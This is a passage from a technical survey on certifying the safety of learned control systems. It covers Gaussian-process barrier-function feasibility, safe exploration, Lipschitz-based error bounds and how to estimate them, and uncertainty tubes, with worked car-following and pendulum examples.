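The boundary is slightly less strict when a single bound covers the errors in drift and gain together, as in the program of Long and colleagues, because the two errors cannot both reach the bound at once. A moderate input can then help even where ‖p‖ is below ‖∇h‖e_F, though a large one cannot.

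Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*, prove a more general test for errors that differ between input directions. They fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction a standard deviation σ, to the error in ḣ. The margin is βσ for a suitable factor β, and σ² is a quadratic function of the input. Let C be the matrix of its purely quadratic part, so that for large inputs in a direction d the margin grows in proportion to β√(dᵀCd), while the predicted benefit grows in proportion to |p · d|. Some direction has a benefit that outgrows its margin exactly when the matrix

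β²C − ppᵀ

has a negative eigenvalue. The corresponding eigenvector is a direction in which a large enough input is safe. It need not be the direction p that raises h fastest according to the model, because the data may say more about another one. If all directions are equally uncertain, the test reduces to ‖p‖ > s. When the smallest eigenvalue is not negative, the program may still have a solution, and the paper gives the exact conditions for those cases too.

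### Limited inputs

If the allowed inputs are those with ‖u‖ ≤ u_max, the same argument shows that a state is feasible exactly when

q ≤ u_max · max(‖p‖ − s, 0)

Take a car that follows another car driving at a constant 14 m/s. It has to keep a distance z of at least 1.8 times its own speed v (in metres and metres per second), so h = z − 1.8v. The input is the commanded acceleration, and the learned model is v̇ = u. The equation for the distance, ż = 14 − v, is exact, so only the acceleration can be wrong, and 1.8 takes the place of ‖∇h‖ in the margin. Suppose that the car is at the edge of the safe set, with h = 0 and v = 20, and that e_f = 0.2. Then p = −1.8, q = 6 + 1.8 × 0.2 = 6.36 and s = 1.8e_g, and the car has to brake at

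6.36 / (1.8(1 − e_g))

| Bound on the gain error, e_g | Braking required (m/s²) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 |
| 0.3 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.1 |
| 0.6 | 8.8 |
| 0.9 | 35.3 |
| 1 or more | no amount is enough |

Any e_g below 1 would be enough if braking were unlimited, but with brakes that can deliver at most 8 m/s², e_g has to be below about 0.56.

The limit on the inputs also matters for the error bound, because the theorem behind Castañeda and colleagues' margin covers only inputs in a bounded set. Their feasibility test places no limit on the inputs, so at a state that barely passes the test, the input that the program needs may lie outside that set.

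### No solution where the filter is needed

Deep inside the safe set, γh is large enough to make q negative, so zero input satisfies the condition even if nothing is known about the gain. Suppose that γ = 1, e_g = 1, and the car in the example is coasting at 20 m/s. The filter has a solution as long as h is at least 6.36 metres. Below that, the car needs to brake, but the filter has no solution because the model does not establish that braking slows the car.

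Ordinary operation tends to leave the effect of the control uncertain. If every measurement near some state used the same input c, the data determine the sum F₀ + Gc but cannot separate the drift F₀ from the gain G. More generally, a controller designed for performance applies inputs in a few directions, and the uncertainty stays high in the others. The relevant data are then missing when the state nears the edge of the safe set and the filter first has to use one of those other directions.

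Basic physics can sometimes supply information missing from the data. If we know only that the car's mass is between 1,000 and 4,000 kg, the gain from wheel force to acceleration is within 60% of the midpoint of its range, so the test succeeds before the first measurement. The methods below matter more for systems where the direction of the control's effect is uncertain.

If an experiment can be repeated, one option is to end the episode when the program has no solution, add the new data, and try again. Castañeda and colleagues did this with a simulated car that had twice the mass and rolling resistance used in its model. A filter that didn't allow for model error broke the distance rule after about seven seconds. Their cone program always became infeasible before the car broke the rule. After seven episodes and 189 data points, the car completed the run, closely matching a controller that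 used the true dynamics. Each solution took about 7.4 milliseconds on a laptop. A car on a road can't end the episode, though, and still needs an input when none can be certified.

### Measuring before the direction is needed

A follow-up paper, *Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Choi and colleagues, 2022), ensures that the situation never arises. Its controller monitors the smallest eigenvalue λ of the matrix β²C − ppᵀ. As long as λ is below a threshold slightly under zero, a safe direction is known and the controller applies the solution of the cone program. If λ reaches the threshold, the controller applies an input along the safe direction, measures the response and adds it to the data, which lowers λ again. It also takes measurements at regular intervals to improve performance. For the car, this means tapping the brakes now and then while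 the vehicle in front is still far away.

They prove that the state stays in the safe set with probability at least 1 − δ, for a δ that the designer chooses. The proof assumes that

- h is a valid barrier function for the true system
- a safe direction is known at the start, from the model or from a few measurements
- the input influences h at every state, and the learned gain along ∇h never vanishes on the trajectory
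- a new measurement never makes the learned gain vanish along the direction just tried
- the functions in the program are smooth enough

They also show that, between data updates, the input from the cone program does not jump as the state changes, provided λ is negative.

In simulation, the car started with no data at 20 m/s, 100 metres behind the other car, and stayed safe. The same controller with only the regular measurements failed because λ became positive and the program had no solution once the car needed to slow down. Starting without data did make the car brake at times just to learn, which it never had to do when it started with a good data set.

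The proof treats the update as immediate, so it sets no limit on how long a measurement may take. When λ reaches the threshold, one measurement brings it back below zero, because the input can be made large enough for its effect to far exceed the noise. With real brakes, several measurements might be necessary, and the car keeps moving during each of them. Starting early leaves time for these measurements, but the theorem does not specify how early is enough.

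### Exploring when the filter has no solution

*Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) does not require a known safe direction. Its method allows the filter to have no solution at times, then learns fast enough to recover. The filter uses the lowest value of ḣ that the error bound allows for each input. When no input makes this value high enough, the controller switches to the input with the highest ḣ that the bound allows. Either the actual ḣ is close to this highest value, or the measurement shows that it is lower and narrows the bound for that input.

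The key assumption is that on the true system some allowed input always achieves ḣ ≥ −γh + ε, for a known ε > 0. The filter requires only ḣ ≥ −γh + ε/2. During exploration, the highest value of ḣ that the bound allows for the chosen input is at least −γh + ε, because it cannot be below what the best input really achieves. The lowest value is at most −γh + ε/2, since otherwise the filter would have had a solution. The highest and lowest values therefore differ by at least ε/2, so the controller explores only where its model is still uncertain. For sufficiently smooth models, the sum of the squared differences over all measurements grows more slowly than the number of measurements. The differences therefore cannot all stay at or above ε/2, and after some number N of measurements the filter has a solution everywhere in the safe set.

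The remaining question is whether the controller can take N measurements in time. Let ν be a known bound on the speed ‖ẋ‖ of the state, and L_h the Lipschitz constant of h. In a sampling interval Δt, γh can fall by at most γL_hνΔt. The surplus in the filter makes h rise whenever γh is below ε/2 and the filter has a solution, so only exploration can use up this last stretch. The state stays safe if

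Δt < ε / (2γL_hνN)

(The printed theorem reverses the inequality and omits the factor of 2, but the proof needs the form used here.) N grows at least as fast as 1/ε², so halving ε makes the permitted interval at least eight times shorter.

The guarantee again holds with probability at least 1 − δ, provided the state starts with γh ≥ ε. Besides ε and ν, the designer has to know a bound on the RKHS norm of the dynamics, which measures how complex they are relative to the Gaussian process.

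An earlier paper, *Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2023), explores in the same way but sets the measurement interval when the filter loses its solution. It divides the shortest possible time to the edge of the safe set by the number of measurements needed. If the example car is 10 metres inside the edge, moving at 20 m/s, and might accelerate at 8 m/s² because the controller wrongly treats this as safe, it could reach the edge in a little under half a second. To take 100 measurements in that time, it would need one every 4.5 milliseconds, which is less time than the cone program of Castañeda and colleagues took to solve. The earlier method has no reserve like ε/2 in the filter, so the state may already be very close to the edge when exploration starts, and the interval then shrinks towards zero.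 In the later method, one fixed interval is enough.

The 2023 paper also gives a way to obtain ε. If h satisfies the ordinary barrier condition on a slightly larger region, then h + ε/γ satisfies it with surplus ε. The designer must then accept states down to h = −ε/γ, much as in input-to-state safety.

Both papers report the same two simulations, with a sampling interval of 10 microseconds. A car with no prior model of its dynamics explored on and off for about six seconds, after which the filter always had a solution. A quadrotor whose model did not include the effect of its controls needed about two seconds. Neither vehicle left its safe set. In the 2023 paper, Capone and colleagues chose the interval by hand because the number of measurements in their theorem can be very conservative. The simulations therefore show that the exploration works at that sampling interval, but not that the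 theorem's condition was met.

Most machines are also far too slow to sample every ten microseconds. The controller has to measure the rate of change of the state, update the model and choose a new input in that time, and one cone program took 7.4 milliseconds, which is 740 times as long. Capone and colleagues tested slower sampling in 100 runs from different starting states, comparing their exploration method with random inputs. Their method failed less often, but at low sampling rates it also let the state leave the safe set.

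## Lipschitz bounds: from errors at sampled points to errors everywhere

The robust conditions take the error bound as given. Measurements provide the residual, up to noise, at the sampled states and inputs, but a certificate also needs a bound at unmeasured states. This requires an assumption that links those states to the measured ones. The simplest is a limit on how fast the dynamics can change with the state, called a Lipschitz constant.

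### The nearest-sample bound

Write z for the state and input together, and let zᵢ be the sample closest to z. The residual at z is the sum of three differences:

F(z) − F̂(z) = [F(z) − F(zᵢ)] + [F(zᵢ) − F̂(zᵢ)] + [F̂(zᵢ) − F̂(z)]

Let δ be a distance within which every z in the domain has a sample. Let K_f be a Lipschitz constant of the true system and K_φ one of the learned model, which is usually a neural network. Between z and zᵢ the true dynamics change by at most K_f δ, and the model by at most K_φ δ. If α is the largest error at any sample, then

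‖e(z)‖ ≤ (K_f + K_φ)δ + α

The right-hand side can serve as r in the robust conditions, and the bound holds at every state. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) contrasts such guarantees with purely statistical ones, which cannot rule out every violation with finitely many samples.

The formula adds the Lipschitz constants of the model and the true system to cover the case where one rises while the other falls. If the model's slopes were also accurate, the residual would change much more slowly than this bound allows, but proving that would require knowing the true system's slopes.

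### Learning the dynamics, the controller and the Lyapunov function together

Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, turned this bound into a complete design method. It is an early one, and later work has moved on from it, but the paper prints the numbers that go into its bounds, so a reader can check them. The method works as follows:

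1. Sample states and inputs at random, record the true rate of change at each, and fit a network F̂ with one hidden layer of 100 to 200 neurons.
2. Compute an upper bound K_φ on the network's Lipschitz constant with LipSDP, an optimization method made for this purpose.
3. Train a controller and a second, very small network V together, so that V is positive and decreases along the learned model. The training objective also penalizes a large gradient of V, because the margin is proportional to it.
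4. Multiply the error bound by the largest ‖∇V‖ to get the margin β. Then have a solver search the whole region for a state where V ≤ 0 or ∇V · F̂ ≥ −β.
5. If the solver finds such a state, add it to the training data and go back to step 3. If it proves that there is none, V decreases along the trajectories of the true system.

The solver skips a small ball around the target. Zhou and colleagues handle that ball with a separate local proof, the second repair described earlier. They assume that the designer knows the linear approximation of the dynamics at the target, and that a linear controller based on it stabilizes a region containing the ball.

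They tested the method in simulation on an oscillator without an input, a unicycle following a circular path, and an inverted pendulum. Using the true equations, they confirmed that V was a Lyapunov function for the true system in all three cases. For the oscillator, the certified region was larger than the one from a classical linear design and about as large as the one the same approach finds when given the true dynamics. These results show that the training works well on these systems, but not that the error bound proved V valid, which depends on the numerical values in the bound.

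For the unicycle, Zhou and colleagues give K_f < 45, K_φ = 108, δ = 0.0001 and α = 0.007. For the pendulum they give K_f < 33.214, K_φ = 633.806, δ = 0.00005 and α = 0.005. Putting these into the formula gives:

| | Unicycle | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the true system, K_f δ | 0.0045 | 0.0017 |
| Change in the network, K_φ δ | 0.0108 | 0.0317 |
| Largest error at a sample, α | 0.0070 | 0.0050 |
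| Error bound | 0.0223 | 0.0384 |
| Largest gradient of V | 4.43 | 0.51 |
| Margin needed | 0.0988 | 0.0196 |
| Margin used, β | 0.1 | 0.02 |

Both margins are large enough, by about 1% and 2%. In both cases the largest term comes from the network. For the pendulum, that term makes up 83% of the error bound, and the true system's term makes up 4%.

A network can fit the pendulum closely and still have a K_φ far above the pendulum's Lipschitz constant. Zhou and colleagues prove that a network exists that fits as well as desired and has a Lipschitz constant as close as desired to the true one, but ordinary training does not aim for such a network. LipSDP also gives only an upper bound, which may be well above the network's real constant. If K_φ had also been 33, the same margin would have allowed a δ about ten times as large.

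### How many samples the bound needs

Both error bounds depend on a very small δ, and the paper does not print the number of samples behind either value. Geometry gives a minimum, however. The pendulum's domain contains all states of norm up to 4, combined with all torques between −20 and 20. That is a cylinder with a volume of about 2,010. Each sample covers a ball of radius δ, whose volume is about 5.2 × 10⁻¹³. Covering the cylinder therefore takes at least

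2,010 / (5.2 × 10⁻¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁵ samples

At a thousand measurements per second, this would take more than 100,000 years. The same calculation for the unicycle (states of norm up to 0.8, inputs up to 5) gives about 5 × 10¹² samples. The paper does not report these counts, but they follow from its domains and values of δ. The experiments therefore could not have used a data set whose largest gap was the printed δ.

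For the oscillator, which has two state variables and no input, Zhou and colleagues drew nine million random points from a square with sides of length 3, or a million per unit of area. Neighbouring points on a regular grid of that density would be 0.001 apart, but random points leave larger gaps. A disc of radius r is empty with probability exp(−10⁶πr²), and there are roughly nine million places where a gap could be. The radius of the largest empty disc therefore satisfies 10⁶πr² ≈ ln(9 × 10⁶) ≈ 16, which gives r ≈ 0.0023. The oscillator's Lipschitz constant is about 2.5 on this region, so a gap of this size adds about 0.006 to the error bound, and the network's Lipschitz constant adds at least about as much again. The largest error at a sampled point was 0.0085, so the sampled error and the gaps contribute similar amounts to the bound.

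With a third dimension, the nine million samples are far too few. Even if they were spread over the pendulum's domain in the best possible way, the largest gap would be about 0.04. The error bound would then be about 25, but V can tolerate only 0.039.

One reply is that the samples do not have to cover the whole cylinder. The proof needs the bound only at the controller's own inputs, so it is enough to cover the pairs (x, π(x)). These form a two-dimensional surface. For the pendulum, the learned controller is

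u = 20 tanh(−23.3θ − 5.27θ̇)

where θ is the angle from upright. It swings from full torque one way to full torque the other way within a narrow band of states, so the surface has a steep cliff in it. Its area is about 370, compared with 50 for the disc of states below it, and covering it at the printed δ takes about 5 × 10¹⁰ samples. For the unicycle, with its gentler controller and larger δ, the number is about half a billion.

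So the reply is good, and it means a fast simulator could collect enough samples for the unicycle. Sampling a real pendulum would still take about a year and a half at a thousand measurements per second, and each measurement would have to be taken at the right state. The surface also moves whenever training changes the controller, so sampling has to come after training and start again if the solver then rejects V.

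Knowing which variables matter can reduce the number of samples needed much further. In the pendulum's equation, only sin θ is nonlinear. A designer who knew the other terms would only have to learn a function of one variable on an interval of length 8, which 80,000 samples would cover at the printed δ. Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues (2019) use this kind of structure in *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation*. The unknown part of their dynamics depends on a few combinations of the state variables, and they use a statistical method to identify the relevant variables.

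### Whether the Lipschitz constant can be known

Computing K_φ is possible because the designer has the network. K_f belongs to the system that nobody has equations for. Zhou and colleagues state openly that they assume it is known, and for the pendulum it is easy to see where their value came from. The true equation is

θ̈ = (mgℓ sin θ + u − 0.1θ̇) / (mℓ²)

with m = 0.15, ℓ = 0.5 and g = 9.81. The largest possible length of its gradient is √(19.62² + 26.67² + 2.67²) = 33.214, exactly the printed bound. For the unicycle they bounded the matrix of partial derivatives of the true dynamics, which also requires the equations. The experiments therefore test what a designer could prove if K_f were known, which is a fair thing to test, but they do not show how to find it.

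Data alone cannot provide it. Any two samples give a slope,

‖F(zᵢ) − F(zⱼ)‖ / ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖

and by definition no slope is larger than K_f. The largest observed slope is therefore a lower bound on K_f, whereas the error formula needs an upper bound.

More data does not fix this. Take any point c whose nearest sample is a distance δ away, and add to the true dynamics a spike of height A:

s(z) = max(0, A − (A/δ)‖z − c‖)

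The spike is zero at every sample, so the systems with and without it produce the same data. At c they differ by A, which can be arbitrarily large. In the pendulum example, a spike of height 0.05 uses up the whole margin. With gaps of 0.00005, it would need a slope of 1,000. Denser samples force the spike to be narrower and steeper, but they never rule it out. *Functions with average smoothness* (2020) makes the same point in learning theory, showing that one pair of points can make the Lipschitz constant arbitrarily large even if the function is nearly constant everywhere else. The paper replaces the constant with an average, which is sensible for predicting well on average but not enough for a certificate, which has to hold at every state.

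Samples can miss features of even ordinary functions. In the example system, f(x) = exp(−x²) sin(10x) is zero at every multiple of π/10, so samples at those points would suggest a Lipschitz constant of 0, when the true one is 10. Real machines also have parts that stick, slip or touch something, which changes the dynamics abruptly over a very small range of states.

An upper bound has to come from knowledge about the system, usually from physics, but this knowledge can be rough. In the pendulum case, with everything else unchanged, the printed margin would be large enough for any K_f up to about 50. An engineer who trusted the form of the equation and knew the mass and length to within 10% could prove that K_f is at most 43. But that engineer would do better to treat the mass and length as uncertain parameters, as Cohen and colleagues do, and would then hardly need the network. The Lipschitz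 approach is most useful when the form of the equations is unknown but their slope can still be bounded, which is also when the bound is hardest to justify.

### Estimating the constant anyway

Many designers estimate K_f from data. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) does this for the building, because its thermal simulator has no simple formula to analyse. The paper takes the largest slope between recorded transitions, which estimates the building's constants from below, so the true values may be larger. For the neural-network controller, it uses LipSDP to compute a proven upper bound, which is tighter than the product of the layers' largest stretching factors.

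Noise complicates this estimate, because two close samples with opposite errors can produce an enormous slope. Jin, Khajenejad and Yong (2020), in *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction*, subtract the largest possible effect of measurement noise from the slope's numerator and add it to the denominator. They then use a standard result from learning theory to argue that, with enough samples, the estimate is close to the true constant with high probability. That result requires about 460 samples for a 99% chance of an error below 1%. The "error" here is the share of cases steeper than the estimate, regardless of how much steeper they are, so an estimate could meet this standard and still miss a narrow spike that accounts for a millionth of the cases.

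Another approach is to start with a low estimate of the Lipschitz constant and raise it whenever new data contain a steeper slope. In *Lipschitz Interpolation*, Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023) prove that predictions made with such "lazily adapted" constants converge to the true function as samples fill the domain, even with bounded noise. This is reassuring for a system that keeps learning, but convergence in the limit does not establish whether the estimate is high enough after any given number of samples.

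K_f can also be estimated with extreme-value statistics, by extrapolating beyond the largest sampled slope. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes the procedure, which goes back to Wood and Zhang in 1996. It draws many batches of pairs, records the largest slope in each batch, and fits a reverse Weibull distribution, a standard model for maxima with an upper limit, to these slopes. The fitted limit is the estimate of K_f. This works if the slopes near the maximum are distributed as the model assumes and the batches contain some of them. A spike in the slope that no batch has sampled doesn't affect the fit. *Data-Driven Incremental GAS Certificate of Nonlinear Homogeneous Networks* (2025), which uses a version of this method, notes that the estimate converges to the true constant only in the limit of infinite data, and that with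 limited data it holds at best with some confidence level.

Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate the whole distribution of slopes instead. They smooth the observed slopes into a density curve and take the largest slope at which the curve is still above a small threshold. Smoothing spreads the curve past the largest observed slope, so the estimate tends to be high. They avoid the older method of multiplying the largest observed slope by a safety factor because it is provably unreliable. For example, if the observed slopes are all zero, the estimate is zero whatever the factor. On five test functions of one variable, with 100 or 500 samples and 100 runs for each setting, their estimate was always above the true constant, usually not by much. For a function with a constant of 8.378, it averaged 8.97 with 100 samples and 8.51 with 500.

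Their theorem is weaker than these results suggest. It assumes that the function is twice continuously differentiable and that the sampled region contains a place where the function is as steep as it gets anywhere. It then considers the chance that two samples fall close to the steepest point, on opposite sides of it along the direction of the slope. For the largest observed slope to fall short of K_f by no more than a given small amount, with a given probability, the number of samples has to grow like

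1 / (shortfall)^(2d−1)

where d is the number of variables. Halving the shortfall takes twice as many samples for one variable, 32 times as many for three and about 2,000 times as many for six. The formula also contains a constant that depends on how sharply the function can curve. Without a bound on the curvature, nobody can say how many samples are enough, and with one, the spike argument no longer applies, because the slope between samples cannot be much larger than the slope nearby. So the assumption has moved from the slope to the rate at which the slope changes. The theorem also concerns only the largest observed slope. It does not prove that the smoothed estimate lies above K_f, which is what the controller design needs.

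Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, writes that an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant cannot be estimated without sampling every point. Despite the title, the theorem is about a lower confidence bound. For each candidate constant, the method tests whether any function with that constant could plausibly have produced the noisy data, and it takes the smallest candidate that passes as the bound. Keslin proves that this bound approaches the true constant as the number of sampled points grows, assuming normally distributed noise, a closed and bounded domain and at least four measurements at each point. Lowering the confidence level makes the bound overshoot the true constant more often, but the theorem does not quantify how often.

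All of these estimators can be useful. An estimate that is too high only reduces performance, so a designer can add a generous margin. But if a certificate uses an estimated K_f, its conclusion is guaranteed only if the estimate is high enough, and the designer cannot verify that from the data.

### Getting more out of a known constant

Suppose that a valid K_f is available after all. The nearest-sample formula then wastes information, since it uses only one sample at a time and pays for the steepness of the network. Lipschitz interpolation avoids both problems. For each component of the dynamics, every sample limits the value at z from above and below, and the method takes the tightest of these limits:

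upper(z) = min over i of [F(zᵢ) + K_f‖z − zᵢ‖]

lower(z) = max over i of [F(zᵢ) − K_f‖z − zᵢ‖]

Huang and colleagues predict the midpoint between the two curves, so the error is at most half the distance between them. For example, suppose K_f = 1 and the function is 0 at z = 0 and 0.8 at z = 1. At z = 0.5, the left sample limits the function to between −0.5 and 0.5, and the right sample limits it to between 0.3 and 1.3. The value therefore lies between 0.3 and 0.5, and the prediction of 0.4 is wrong by at most 0.1. With only one of the samples, the error could be as large as 0.5. The second sample helps most where the function changes at close to the maximum rate, K_f. If both samples had the same value, the second would not reduce the error bound at z = 0.5.

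Without noise, no method can give tighter bounds from the same information. Both curves pass through all the data and have Lipschitz constant K_f, so either could be the true function. If the curves cross, K_f is too small, but it may still be too small if they don't.

A designer who prefers the neural network can keep it. The network's prediction at z is easy to compute, so its error is at most the distance from that prediction to the farther of the two curves, and the bound no longer includes K_φ. In the pendulum example, this would remove by far the largest term in the bound.

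With noisy data, the curves have to move apart by the size of the noise. For unknown dynamics, Jin and colleagues derive this amount as the bound on the process noise, plus the bound on the measurement noise, plus K_f times the error in the measured state. The noise must therefore be bounded, which rules out normally distributed noise. The minimum and maximum are taken over all samples, which is slow for large data sets. Jin and colleagues point out that the curves remain valid if some samples are left out, since using fewer samples can only move them further apart. In their tests, using just the nearest few greatly reduced computing time but lost some accuracy.

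Another improvement is to let the Lipschitz constant and the sample spacing vary from region to region. The tolerated error typically shrinks in proportion to the distance from the target, so samples have to be closer together near the target. An evenly spaced grid would need that finest spacing everywhere. If the spacing instead grows in proportion to the distance from the target, each ring between radius R and 2R needs the same number of samples, and ten rings extend the proof from a radius of 1 down to about 0.001.

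Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga (2025), in *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis*, let a solver decide where to sample. They learn no model of the dynamics. Instead they divide the state space into triangles (or their higher-dimensional equivalents) with samples at the corners, and give each region its own Lipschitz bound L_R if one is available. A corner zᵢ proves that V decreases at x if

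∇V(x) · F(zᵢ) + ‖∇V(x)‖ L_R ‖x − zᵢ‖ < 0

Here F is the closed-loop dynamics, so the samples are states only. The solver looks for a state in the region where the inequality fails for every corner. If it finds one, the method measures the system there. If V does not decrease at that state, the method discards V. Otherwise, the region was too coarse, and the new sample divides it. Systems with two or three state variables needed a few thousand samples, which in the best case was less than 0.01% of the number that Zhou and colleagues used. Hsieh and colleagues also prove that some dense enough set of samples will always confirm a true Lyapunov function on a closed and bounded region that excludes the target. They still assume a known, valid Lipschitz bound.

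*Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for barrier functions in discrete time. Each triangle gets a margin proportional to its own diameter, so the method needs dense samples only where the inequality is tight. Because the margin is positive, the method can find only safe sets in which every state on the edge can be moved strictly inward. It misses sets that are invariant but where the best available input takes some edge state to another point on the edge. Even so, in one of the paper's two-dimensional tests, the safe set came close to the largest possible one. The method is also limited by the need to divide the space into triangles. The standard technique for this becomes difficult above six dimensions, though newer ones reach 17.

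Local constants make the bound tighter but no easier to justify, because each region needs its own upper bound. *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (2025) recomputes local constants at every control step by changing the state or the input very slightly and measuring how much the predicted next state changes. This takes little computation and keeps the constants up to date, but it measures the slope at only one point, and the slope may be larger a short distance away. The paper calls the resulting bounds practical and leaves the stronger guarantees of a global constant to future work.

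## Gaussian-process confidence tubes

Lipschitz bounds require bounded noise and do not use the fact that errors in repeated measurements average out. Gaussian-process regression requires a more detailed assumption about the unknown function, but it can handle normally distributed noise, and its error bound is narrow where there are data and wide elsewhere.

### The prediction and its standard deviation

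Let f be an unknown function with a single output, such as the part of one state variable's dynamics that the designer's equations omit. The designer has N measurements yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + nᵢ, where nᵢ is noise with standard deviation σₙ.

The method requires a kernel k(x, x′), which describes how strongly the values of f at x and x′ are related before any data come in. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel

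k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/ℓ²)

The kernel equals 1 when the two points coincide and 0.37 when they are a distance ℓ apart. A short lengthscale ℓ allows f to change quickly, so a measurement gives little information about f at nearby states. Other kernels describe straight lines, polynomials or rougher functions. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues, 2025) reviews the options.

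Let K be the matrix of kernel values between the sampled states, and k(x) the list of kernel values between x and each of them. The prediction μ and its standard deviation σ are

w(x) = (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

μ(x) = w(x) · y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x) · w(x)

The prediction is a weighted sum of the measurements. With one measurement y₁ and σₙ = 0.1, the prediction at the sampled state is 0.99y₁ and σ is 0.1. At a distance ℓ from that state, the prediction is 0.36y₁ and σ is 0.93, close to its value of 1 without any data.

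For a fixed kernel, σ depends on where the samples are but not on the measured values, so surprising measurements do not widen the tube. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2021), in *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, bound σ by counting the samples within a given distance d. If there are n of them and the kernel depends only on distance and falls with it, then

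σ²(x) ≤ k(0) − k(d)² / (k(0) + σₙ²/n)

Adding samples at the same distance from x eventually stops reducing this bound, and only closer samples reduce it further. Dense samples along a line through x are enough, so the bound suits data recorded along a trajectory.

### Why two standard deviations are not enough

Many users draw the tube at μ ± 2σ. If f really is a random function of the kind the kernel describes, the true value at any one state lies in this band with a probability of about 95%. But a certificate needs the error bound at every state the system visits. There are two kinds of guarantee for a half-width η(x):

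- pointwise: for every x, P(|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ η(x)) ≥ 1 − δ
- uniform: P(|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ η(x) for every x) ≥ 1 − δ

If 100 states are far enough apart that their errors are nearly independent, the chance that all 100 errors lie within two standard deviations is below 1%. A controller can make this problem worse because it may choose an input that seems efficient and safe only because the model is wrong there.

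With a uniform bound, the risk does not add up from step to step. With probability 1 − δ the tube contains f everywhere, and then the certificate holds for the whole trajectory, however long. If the controller keeps learning, the bound must also hold for every number of samples N at once. Uniform and pointwise guarantees are easy to confuse. Teutsch and colleagues point out that a corollary by Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025) is called uniform but is in fact pointwise.

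### A fixed function or a random one

A uniform bound needs an assumption about f, and the literature uses two that are quite different.

One assumption is that f is a fixed function whose norm in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) is at most a known number B. The RKHS contains weighted sums of copies of the kernel centred at different points, and the limits of such sums. If f is the sum of cᵢk(·, zᵢ), its squared norm is the sum of cᵢcⱼk(zᵢ, zⱼ) over all pairs. With the squared-exponential kernel, a single bump of height 2 has norm 2, and two such bumps far apart have norm 2.8. Under this kernel, a function of norm B has a Lipschitz constant of at most √2·B/ℓ, so knowing B also gives a Lipschitz constant and rules out narrow spikes that data alone cannot exclude.

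The probability then refers only to the noise. If the designer repeated all the measurements on the same machine many times, the tube would contain f in at least a fraction 1 − δ of the repetitions.

The other assumption is that f is drawn at random from a prior distribution over functions, under which the values at any set of states are jointly normal with covariances given by the kernel. The probability is then over both the function and the noise. If a factory's machines varied exactly as the prior describes, the tube would contain the true function for at least a fraction 1 − δ of the machines that produced the same data. For a single machine, 1 − δ is a degree of belief that is only as reliable as the prior.

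A designer cannot make both assumptions. As Scampicchio and colleagues explain, a random draw lies outside the RKHS with probability one, so no finite B is large enough for it. In *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019) prefer to assume a random function, because B is hard to determine and the RKHS is small compared with the range of functions the prior can approximate.

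### The bound for a random function

Lederer and colleagues derive their bound in two steps. First, place a grid on the state region so that every state is within τ of a grid point. Given the data, the error at each grid point is normally distributed, so it exceeds √β·σ with a probability of at most exp(−β/2). If the grid has M points, the chance that this happens at any of them is at most M·exp(−β/2), which equals δ when

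β = 2 ln(M/δ)

Second, extend the bound to the states in between. Over a distance τ, f changes by at most L_f τ, the prediction by at most L_μ τ, and σ by at most some amount ω(τ), where L_f and L_μ are Lipschitz constants. Hence

η(x) = √β·σ(x) + (L_f + L_μ)τ + √β·ω(τ)

This grid exists only in the proof, so refining it takes no extra measurements, unlike reducing the gaps between samples in the nearest-sample bound. A finer grid only increases a logarithm in β. In a simulation with two state variables, Lederer and colleagues used τ = 10⁻⁸ and δ = 0.01. By their formula, the grid has about 10¹⁸ points and √β is about 9.6. Making the grid spacing a hundred times smaller would raise √β to only 10.5. The grid must be very fine because their bound on ω(τ) shrinks only with the square root of τ.

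The error bound still includes the Lipschitz constant L_f, but multiplied by τ, so a rough overestimate does little harm. Lederer and colleagues also show how to estimate L_f from the prior, which implies a distribution over the function's slopes as well as its values. In their simulation, this estimate was 10 to 100 times too high, but it hardly affected the tube. The chance that the estimate is too low, also 1% in that simulation, adds to δ.

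### Bounds for a fixed function

For a fixed f there is no distribution over functions to use, only the noise. Each measurement is f(xᵢ) plus noise, so the error of the prediction splits into two parts:

f(x) − μ(x) = [f(x) − Σ wᵢ(x)f(xᵢ)] − Σ wᵢ(x)nᵢ

The bracketed term is the error that would remain without noise, because the data do not fully determine f. The last sum is the noise that enters the prediction. All the named bounds start from this decomposition and differ mainly in how they treat the noise.

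In *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021) apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the noise sum by the length of the noise vector times the length of the weight vector. The result is

η(x) = Bσ(x) + σₙ‖w(x)‖·√(N + 2√(N ln(1/δ)) + 2 ln(1/δ))

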